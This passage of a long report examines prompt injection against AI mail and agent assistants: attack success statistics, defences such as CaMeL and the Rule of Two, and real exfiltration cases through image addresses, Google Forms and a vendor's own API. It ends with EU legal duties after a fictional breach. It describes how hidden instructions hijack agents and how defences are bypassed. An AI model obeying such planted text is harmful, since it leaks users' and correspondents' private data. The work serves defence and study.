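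The likely reason is that an average combines easy targets with nearly impossible ones, so repeating the same failed attack is often a waste of effort. If an attack always works in one situation out of ten and never in the other nine, its average success rate stays at 10% even after a hundred attempts in each situation, whereas the formula would give almost 100%.

An attacker who changes the attack after each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one successful page, which worked 52% of the time on average against GPT-4o. With independent tries at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 77% after two tries and 89% after three. Using a different version each time, and so never repeating one that had failed, raised those chances to 82% and 96%. These figures come from only five versions of an approach already known to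 work, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

Attackers can also practise on their own account or their own copy of the assistant, as Zhang and colleagues did with a stand-in agent. The victim may then receive only one email, after hundreds of failures that neither the victim nor the vendor could see. Visible failures are more likely to help the defender, because the vendor may block the sender or the assistant may become suspicious, as Fiu did after about 500 hostile emails.

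The same dependence matters when an attacker sends one email to many people. If 10,000 users of an assistant receive the email and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of victims is 100, whether or not the tries are independent. If the tries were independent, the actual number would nearly always be close to 100. But people who use the same model with the same protections tend to be safe or vulnerable together. Most attacks might then affect nobody, while an occasional one that works on that version of the assistant could affect thousands of people before the vendor blocks it.

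## Designs that limit what a hijacked assistant can do

Neither training nor filters have made any model immune to prompt injection, so some designers assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. They put ordinary software between the model and its tools that blocks actions the user's task doesn't call for.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared the two approaches on two small open models, with 156 attacks per model against each defence. Behind the strictest software check, the models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the check let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks. A warning in the prompt lowered the rate at which the smaller model obeyed the attacker only from 67% to 65%, and the larger model's from 86% to 55%. Marking outside text and adding a second model as a detector cut the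 rates to 12% and 0%.

Filtering therefore did better than the software check on the larger model. But the attacks were the same for every defence, while a real attacker can reword a message until it gets past a filter. Rewording helps much less against a check that examines only the assistant's action.

### Can anyone prevent injection altogether?

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types a command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with *parameterised queries*, which fix the command's structure before the visitor's text goes in, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no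 place for such a barrier, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

This argument applies to current models and doesn't rule out a future design with separate channels, but recent evidence supports it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tested twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

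Better models still lower the risk. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested each of five unprotected models on 949 tasks containing injections. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, so part of its resistance may be a general tendency to refuse. Attacks on the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded only 2.1% of the time, probably because it failed at most tasks, including the attacker's. Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* quotes Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, who thinks models have improved but are still "very, very far from being reliable".

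Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. That is right about a determined attacker targeting a particular victim, but it understates how much an imperfect defense helps against crude injections, which a better model may ignore. Most of the injections that surveys have found on the web are of this kind.

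David C recommends that a model have only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Few people would let a stranger search their mailbox, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the mailbox either. Taken literally, the rule would prevent most of what people want an assistant to do with email.

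### How CaMeL handles one request

CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") avoids this problem by dividing the work between two models. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, including Tramèr, published it in March 2025. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

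A planning model receives Dana's request and a description of the tools, but no notes, emails or files. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name     = read(notes, "document Bob asked for")
address  = read(notes, "Bob's email address")
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model. For the two `read` lines, it calls an isolated reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value in the requested format.

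Now suppose an outsider has added a hidden line to the shared notes, instructing any assistant to replace Bob's address with the outsider's and to forward the payroll folder as well. The reading model may follow the instruction, but it can't forward anything, and the program contains no step that opens the payroll folder, so the folder isn't sent. The address replacement still works at this point, because the reading model can return the outsider's address as Bob's.

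Willison proposed the split between a privileged and a quarantined model in 2023, and the CaMeL paper identifies the false address as the flaw in that proposal. To fix this, CaMeL attaches a label, called a *capability*, to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from the notes inherits their label, so the interpreter still has a record that the address came from a document outsiders can edit.

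Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the labels and allows or denies the action. Dana's policy might allow emails only to known contacts. The outsider's address isn't among them, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks Dana to approve the address. If Bob is a new contact, the interpreter will also ask Dana to approve his real address.

Willison points out that this design can also improve privacy, because the reading model can be small enough to run on Dana's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model would then never receive the notes.

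### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. None of the types of injection attack that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

The loss depends on how well the planning model can write a whole program in advance, which is harder than reacting to each result. On a separate set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The loss should keep shrinking as models get better at planning, which is an unusual advantage for a security measure.

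Some requests don't fit the design at all. If Dana asks the assistant to do whatever Bob's latest email asks, the planning model can't write the steps, because they are in text it isn't allowed to read. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder case, in which an email from Bob about a hotel can link to a shared document with the booking details. A plan written before anyone opened the email won't include permission to open that document. The program may also find a message from the wrong Bob.

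Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and admits he hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud, so most owners of a personal assistant would probably struggle to do this well. Labels can also be wrong from the start, because CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, even if the user has pasted in a stranger's text.

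The perfect security scores also come from fixed sets of attacks, as Narisetty and colleagues warn. They tested an attack tailored to Progent, a related system that checks each tool call against rules. Progent cut the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but they used only one weak model and one handwritten attack.

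### Later designs

Several groups have extended CaMeL to other kinds of assistants. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that click and type on a screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a program that handles whatever might appear there, such as a login page or a cookie banner. Programs grew from an average of 52 lines to 213, and from four branches to about 40. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the protection.

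An attacker can still influence which branch of its plan this agent follows. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent this, because they can restrict who receives an email but provide no general way to distinguish a safe click from a dangerous one.

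Another gap appears when one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked the coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across the five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

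CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step. Before any tool runs, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the planning model, which tries to fix the program. CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

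*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that lets the model react to results as it works but gives it very little private data to leak. For example, when a tool returns an invoice, the model receives a reference number and a short summary, while separate software holds the original. To send the invoice, the model proposes a complete request, including the recipient. A policy engine approves that exact request, and any change to the request invalidates the approval. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, 0.64% of attacks succeeded, compared with 31.48% for an unprotected agent, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The summaries can still reveal some private data because the model needs some information to work with.

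For designs of this family, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal model of agents and a theorem that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that passes a test for being trusted. The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that in FIDES, another system that labels data, anything a developer forgets to label counts as trusted.

### Giving up some access

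Most people can't rebuild their assistant around CaMeL, but they can remove part of the lethal trifecta. Meta published a guideline for this, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

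If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise the agent. Under this rule, Dana's assistant could read all incoming mail and private files but leave its replies as drafts. Or Dana could let it send mail by itself but not let it read messages from strangers.

The rule is easy to remember, but an agent with only two of the properties isn't always safe. An agent with no access to private data can still do damage if it follows a stranger's instructions to post messages or delete things. Memory also makes it harder to apply the rule to a single session, since a false memory planted in one session becomes untrusted input in later ones.

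Human supervision is a weak fallback if it is the only barrier. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who never got tired and caught 90% of harmful requests. A hijacked model that kept submitting requests still got a severe action approved in 92.6% of episodes. They suggest having the software automatically refuse requests after a set number. The simulated reviewer is an assumption, but repeated attempts also make an approval more likely with any real reviewer who sometimes misses harmful requests.

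In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that aims to block the ways an attacker could get data out of ChatGPT. It is meant for people at higher risk, such as executives. Browsing works only from stored copies of web pages, so ChatGPT makes no live request that an attacker's server could record. Agent mode and deep research are turned off. Users lose access to current web pages and most of the assistant's ability to act online. A hostile file can still distort an answer. Administrators decide which connected apps keep working, so data may still leak through an app that has permission to send messages.

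Geambasu and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that users instead give up agents that improvise. They compare today's agents to programmers who write a new prototype for every request and immediately run it on real accounts. Their "AI Workflow Store" would hold tested procedures for common tasks. If no procedure matched a request, a team of AI agents, with human experts where needed, would design one, attack it, test it and add it to the store for everyone.

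One example is a request to book the holiday flat that Bob recommended by email. An ordinary agent searches the inbox, where any hostile message might take it over. In the restricted design, a model only classifies incoming emails and extracts booking details. If an email recommends somewhere to stay on an approved site, the mail app shows a booking button. Nothing happens until the user clicks it, so a hijacked classifier could at worst display a button in the wrong place.

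A user with an unusual request would have to wait for a new procedure or accept a refusal. Geambasu and colleagues also consider letting the agent improvise in the meantime, but that gives up the protection on unfamiliar tasks. The proposal depends on two untested hypotheses: that AI can do this engineering well, and that enough people make similar requests to justify the expense. Attackers would also target the store, as they did ClawHub.

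### Closing one exit is not enough

Relying on one strong restriction can fail, as Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) show for OpenClaw in *MATRA*. MATRA is a method for estimating the risk of a particular installation. In their example, a developer who runs a small booking website uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails, query the customer database and report back through Telegram, a messaging app. A malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment to steal other customers' records.

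An attacker has to manipulate the model and get the data out. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of each step as low, moderate or high. An attacker will choose the easiest route, so each step gets the rating of its most promising route. Both steps have to succeed, so the theft as a whole gets the lower of the two ratings. They combine that rating with the harm, which is high for customer records, to get a risk score between 1 and 9.

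With OpenClaw's default settings, both parts are highly likely and the score is 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network connection blocks commands that upload the records, but the score stays at 9.

| Way out | Default | Sandbox without network | Sandbox, recipient list and output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload by command | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email | Open | Open | Approved recipients only |
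| Image that Telegram loads automatically | Open | Open | Address removed or rewritten |
| Link in a Telegram message | Needs a click | Needs a click | Address removed or rewritten |
| **Risk score** | **9** | **9** | **3** |

OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email the records to the attacker. It can also put them in the address of an image, which Telegram fetches as soon as the message arrives. The score falls to 3 only when the developer both restricts email recipients and filters web addresses out of the agent's replies. The likelihood of manipulation stays high because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

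These scores are expert judgements on a coarse scale, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean theft becomes a third as likely. Another analyst might also know of an exit that this one missed. Whatever the exact ratings, closing the other exits gains little while one easy exit remains.

### Permitted services that store or relay data

The lower score also assumes that the list of recipients and the output filter work. Aljumaily and colleagues tested how much the details of such controls matter, using 33 attack variants that would do harm if not blocked. A simple list of permitted tools would have let 27 through. Basic checks on what the model passed to each tool still admitted 18, because attackers could add a second recipient or use an address that resembled a permitted one. Stricter checks admitted six, and a monitor that tied permissions to the user's current task admitted one.

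Some restrictions still leave a way to send data out. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes an attack on Rovo, an assistant for Atlassian's workplace products. A user uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some work tickets. Rovo added the contents of tickets and internal documents to the attacker's web address and opened it. This worked even when the organisation had turned off web search, because the setting removed the search tool but left the tool for opening search results. Rovo also displayed images from its own replies, which gave attackers a second way to get data out. PromptArmor told Atlassian on 23 May and published more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

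Rovo lacked a proper allow-list for web addresses. The email app Superhuman had one, and PromptArmor still got data out in January 2026. The app could load images only from permitted sites, but these included Google Docs, which also hosts Google Forms. Loading a specially written web address can fill in and submit a form, sending text to the form's owner. A hostile email made Superhuman's assistant put the contents of other emails into such an address and present it as an image. When the app tried to load the image, it submitted those emails to the attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

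Anthropic's Claude Cowork launched that month with a stricter list of allowed addresses. Its code ran in an isolated machine that could reach very few outside addresses, but one of them was Anthropic's own programming interface. PromptArmor showed that a hidden instruction in a file could make Claude use the attacker's key to upload the user's documents through that interface to the attacker's Anthropic account.

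In the Copilot attacks, Teams and Bing relayed data to the attacker's server. Google Forms and Anthropic's interface stored stolen data themselves, so attackers who used them needed no server of their own. Any site where strangers can open accounts may be usable in the same way, including most of the sites people want on an allow-list. A safer list would specify the account that may receive data as well as the site. For Cowork, this would mean accepting uploads only with the user's own key.

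### Permissions, tokens and logs

No list of the ways data can leave is likely to be complete, so it also matters how much an assistant can reach. Read access to one folder exposes less than access to a whole drive, and an assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need to send it. Narrow permissions also help when there is no attacker. Van hamme and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent drops the word "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too. Read-only access to the database would have prevented this, though the developer would have had to make the change by hand.

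An access token that expires after an hour limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. The thief can keep access for longer by also taking the refresh token that renews it, as the Drift intruder could. SecureClaw sets a tighter limit by making each approval valid for a single request. For a personal assistant, a reasonable compromise is a token that lasts for one task, with a fresh sign-in for anything involving money or passwords.

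Giving the assistant a separate account protects any data the owner keeps out of it. Dana could give the assistant its own mailbox and forward only the messages it needs to handle. A successful injection would then expose those messages rather than ten years of correspondence. But Dana could no longer ask about an old email without first finding and forwarding it, and for many people, being able to skip that search is the main reason to have an assistant. Keeping login codes and password resets out of the assistant's mailbox is an easier first step.

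David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker often has to refine an attack, so failures may appear before the first success. Watching for failures works less well against an attacker who practises on their own copy of the assistant. These logs need restricted access and a deletion date.

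When something goes wrong, the owner has to be able to cut off the assistant's access quickly. Uninstalling an app may leave its access tokens valid, so it is safer to revoke access in the settings of each connected service, such as the Google or Microsoft account. A list of the services the assistant can reach, made in advance, saves time. The owner should then replace any passwords or keys that were in emails or files the assistant could read, as Drift's customers had to. Before anyone reconnects the assistant, the owner should also check its scheduled tasks and stored memories, because an instruction planted there could start the theft again.

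## European Union law applied to a leaking assistant

Revoking an assistant's access can stop a theft, but a company whose product has leaked other people's mail also has legal duties, and the first may be due within a day. Quillpost, a fictional Belgian company with 120 employees, sells an assistant that people install on their computers to sort and answer email. The app sends messages to Quillpost's servers, which use a language model rented from a larger developer.

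An outsider sends Quillpost's users an email with hidden text that makes the assistant put the contents of recent messages into an image's web address, much as in EchoLeak. The attack works on 3,000 users, of whom 2,400 use the assistant privately and 600 work for a building firm that bought it for its staff. On Monday 30 November 2026 at 09:00, a Quillpost engineer finds the stolen text in the app's logs and confirms that it went to an outside server.

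Four EU laws may apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software products, the NIS2 Directive covers organisations in important sectors, and the AI Act covers AI systems and models.

### Who is responsible under the GDPR

The GDPR distinguishes between a *controller*, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor*, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Quillpost is probably the controller for its 2,400 private users, because it designed the service and chose what to store. For the other 600, the building firm is the controller and Quillpost is its processor. The firm may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, and needs a contract setting out what Quillpost may do with the mail.

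These roles are harder to assign when an agent chooses its own tools, because it may send data to a service that neither company selected. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) reports that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, made a similar point in February. The agent cannot be the controller, because a controller must be a person or an organisation.

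The regulation also protects everyone who wrote to the 3,000 users or is mentioned in the messages. There may be tens of thousands of these people, and most have probably never heard of Quillpost.

### Appropriate security against an unsolved flaw

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk. They may take into account the state of the art, the cost, and how likely and serious the harm would be. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into the design and, by default, to process only the data needed for each purpose. For example, an assistant that summarises this week's mail does not need ten years of messages.

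Neither article requires perfect security. In 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. The Court also accepted that a person's fear of future misuse of their data can count as damage, for which the controller may owe compensation.

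Quillpost can truthfully argue that nobody has found a complete defence against prompt injection. This might excuse the model's following the hidden text, but it does not explain why the app could load pictures from any server. The disclosure of EchoLeak had made that way of stealing mail public more than a year earlier, and blocking outside pictures costs little. If Quillpost relied only on a filter for suspicious text, it would probably struggle to prove that its security was appropriate. It would have a better case if it had blocked outside pictures and restricted where the app could send data, but the outsider had still found an unknown route through a permitted service.

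According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, guidance from one regulator, the AEPD, lists threats to agents that include direct and indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning, and "shadow leaks", in which an agent gradually reveals sensitive information through exchanges that seem legitimate. The safeguards it suggests include lists of permitted tools and services, filters on the data that passes between stages of a task, limits on the number of steps, and meaningful human oversight. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* adds that the guidance covers injection through outside data and the theft of data by hiding it in web addresses, which is how Quillpost's users lost their mail.

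This guidance makes it hard for a company to argue in late 2026 that it could not have foreseen such an attack. However, the guidance does not make any single safeguard compulsory, and a court could disagree with it.

The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. If the assessment finds a high risk that the controller can't reduce, the controller must consult the regulator before the processing starts. An assistant that reads emails from strangers, searches the whole mailbox and sends messages without approval could plausibly pose such a risk. Quillpost would then have to restrict the assistant or discuss the remaining risk with the regulator, which could forbid the processing.

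### Notifying the regulator and the users

Quillpost is the controller for the private users, so it has to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. A breach is exempt only if it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and theft of private mail clearly doesn't qualify. The notice has to describe what happened, roughly how many people and records were affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. Quillpost can send what it knows by Thursday and add the rest later.

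Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A vague tip from a researcher on the Friday before would not necessarily have started the 72 hours. But Quillpost would have had to investigate the tip promptly, and could not have left it unread over the weekend to gain time. Quillpost is certain of Monday's attack from 09:00, when the engineer finds the stolen text.

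If a breach is likely to create a high risk for people, the controller must also tell them without undue delay. The regulation sets no deadline in hours. Mailboxes contain login codes, medical letters and bank details, so Quillpost should tell its users as soon as it can give them useful advice, such as which passwords to change. Contacting everyone who had written to those users might take disproportionate effort, in which case the regulation allows a public announcement that informs them equally effectively.

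As the building firm's processor, Quillpost has to notify the firm without undue delay. If it does so at 15:00 on Monday, the firm has its own 72 hours, until 15:00 on Thursday, to notify the regulator. The firm can't assume that Quillpost's notice covers its staff.

Violating the security, design or notification duties can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits rise to €20 million and 4% for violating the regulation's basic principles, which include keeping data confidential.

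### When an assistant is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act

The GDPR applies whether an assistant runs on the user's computer or on a website, but whether the CRA applies depends on this difference. According to the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, as summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run on their own systems. Software that users only access remotely usually falls outside the Act.

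Quillpost's app is therefore a covered product, and its servers count as part of it because the Act includes *remote data processing solutions*. These are remote systems that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and that the product needs for one of its functions. Quillpost's app could not summarise mail without the servers.

The rented model is a less certain case. IBF Solutions reports that cloud services outside the manufacturer's responsibility are not covered unless they count as remote data processing. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) for excluding general-purpose cloud services not built for a particular manufacturer. A model sold in the same form to thousands of companies seems to fit that description. Quillpost would still have to assess the risk the model poses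 to its app.

If Quillpost offered the same assistant only through a website, the CRA would probably not apply, even though the outsider could steal the same messages with the same hidden text. By the same test, a browser extension such as Claude in Chrome looks like a product, while a chatbot offered only on its maker's website does not. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the authorities that supervise products are expected to follow it.

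### Reports that manufacturers have owed since September 2026

Most of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, including problems in products already on sale. *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes two triggers for reporting: an actively exploited vulnerability in the product and a severe incident that affects the product's security.

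The CRA defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This seems to cover an app that sends private mail to a stranger because of hidden text, even though Freshfields points out that some attacks on agents need no technical vulnerability, because they manipulate the agent's normal ability to follow instructions. The definition seems to apply even if the app's makers exclude most prompt injection from their own list of vulnerabilities, as OpenClaw's do.

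A flaw is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Quillpost has such evidence. Microsoft had none when it repaired SearchLeak, so that flaw would not have met this test even if the duty had applied at the time. Most flaws that researchers have demonstrated in assistants would not have met it either. Authorities should learn about real thefts from the reports, but not how many assistants are open to attack.

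The theft is probably also a severe incident, because it harmed the app's ability to protect confidential data. Both kinds of report start with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware. The Commission interprets "aware" as the GDPR guidelines do, so these periods also start at 09:00 on Monday.

According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide, the final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. For prompt injection, the 14 days would more plausibly start when Quillpost releases a version that blocks outside pictures than when the model itself is fixed, since blocking pictures reduces the harm even if the model still follows hidden text. If Quillpost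 never released such a measure, the 14 days would never start, although the authorities could demand interim reports.

Quillpost submits these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They go to ENISA and the responsible national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which normally shares them with teams in other countries. A leaked report could help attackers if the attack it describes still works. The European Commission notes that a CSIRT may delay sharing in exceptional cases for justified security reasons.

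Quillpost must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. Unlike the GDPR duty to tell individuals, this duty applies even when the risk to their personal data is not high.

The CRA's provisions on fines do not apply until December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies will not be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but Quillpost, with 120 employees, is too large for that exception.

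### What begins in December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to design their products to meet a list of security requirements. One is that products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. Read literally, this requirement could keep almost every assistant built on a language model off the market, since all of them can follow injected instructions to some extent.

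The Act is probably not that strict. It defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions, and it bases the requirement on an assessment of the product's risks. An assistant that sometimes follows hidden text but cannot send data out would pose a much smaller risk than Quillpost's. The guidance also states that manufacturers cannot remove every risk.

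However, Orrick reports that manufacturers must measure risks against the level of security the Act requires, not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. The GDPR, by contrast, allows companies to take cost into account. If the available measures do not reduce a risk enough, a manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Quillpost might therefore have to remove automatic sending from its app, even if customers wanted the feature and every alternative was expensive.

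Manufacturers will also have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They will have to test products regularly and update the tests when new threats appear.

Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but the Act has stricter procedures for "important" products, which include web browsers, password managers and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes. A product's core function determines its category. A browser with a built-in assistant, such as Comet, would therefore be an important product, but Quillpost's mail app probably would not.

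Older software may escape the new requirements for a while. According to Orrick, a version of a program enters the market when its maker first supplies it, and later downloads of that version do not count as entering the market again. Products that entered the market before 11 December 2027 have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Quillpost could release a version in November 2027 and still offer it the next year without meeting them. An update that changed the app's purpose or significantly altered its security risks would count as a substantial modification. An update that let a read-only mail assistant also send mail would probably qualify.

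### NIS2

NIS2 regulates organisations, not products. It mainly covers those in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing, that have at least 50 employees or both a turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. As a directive, it takes effect through each country's laws.

Quillpost meets the size threshold for NIS2, but whether it belongs to a listed sector is less clear. NIS2's definition of cloud computing can include software that people use over the internet, if it runs on shared computing resources that grow and shrink with demand. The server side of a mail assistant may well fit this definition. NIS2 could also cover a large company that offers an assistant only on its website, so it may fill part of the gap that the CRA leaves.

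Organisations in scope must manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and their management must approve and oversee the measures. Quillpost would have to consider how well the rented model resists prompt injection and what happens when an injection succeeds.

NIS2 requires reports of significant incidents. Under more detailed EU rules from 2024, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data connected with its service, even if few people are affected. Quillpost would have to submit an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

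These periods match the CRA's rules for severe incidents, but complying with one law does not automatically satisfy the other. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* describes an industry coalition's complaint that the guidance leaves cloud services at risk of duplicate duties under the two laws. The coalition represents companies that would benefit from fewer rules, but the two laws do overlap. On Monday morning, Quillpost's staff would have to work out which laws cover their servers while still trying to stop the theft.

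### The AI Act's two cybersecurity duties

Article 15 of the AI Act requires appropriate cybersecurity for *high-risk* AI systems. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output by exploiting their weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection seems to fit this description. But the high-risk category covers uses such as selecting job applicants and judging creditworthiness, along with AI in certain regulated products. It does not normally include an assistant that sorts and answers ordinary mail.

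If the building firm told its assistant to rank job applications, the system could become high-risk. The firm would then take on the provider's legal duties, because it had given the system a purpose that Quillpost did not intend.

Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing *systemic risk*. By default, this includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test the models against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

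The last of these duties mainly concerns dangers such as someone stealing the model or getting around its safety measures. If Quillpost's supplier develops a model in this class, it has to protect the model, but the theft of mail from 3,000 Quillpost users would not by itself show that it had failed to do so. An injection that worked on every product using the model might be different, because it could affect hundreds of millions of people. Under a voluntary code, these developers have five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

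### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed two sets of amendments to EU technology laws under the name "Digital Omnibus". Only the set on AI had become law by December 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the AI amendments were published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. For the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, the requirements now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The new law does not change the start date for the duties on general-purpose models, which was August 2025.

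The deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems also stay the same. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for widespread or critical-infrastructure incidents. Some reports now go to a different authority. The Commission's AI Office now generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those providers must report to it. The AI Office would normally supervise Anthropic's and OpenAI's own assistants, while a national authority would supervise Quillpost, which rents its model.

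The other set of amendments would change the GDPR. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, they would extend the deadline for notifying the regulator of a breach from 72 to 96 hours and require notice only at a higher level of risk. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February, but the amendments are still only a proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions could not start until the Parliament had settled its own position. On 17 November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still described the GDPR changes as planned.

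The 72-hour limit therefore remains in force. A longer limit would only partly help Quillpost, because the company would still have to submit its CRA notification by Thursday. A single place to send all reports might save more work. The Commission proposed one for the whole EU, but White reports that the member states want national ones instead.

### The deadlines in Quillpost's case

The table assumes that Quillpost tells the building firm on Monday at 15:00, submits its fuller notifications on Thursday 3 December, and releases a version that blocks outside pictures on Friday 4 December.

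| Due | Period and trigger | What is due | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | No fixed period; starts when Quillpost becomes aware | Notice to the building firm | GDPR |
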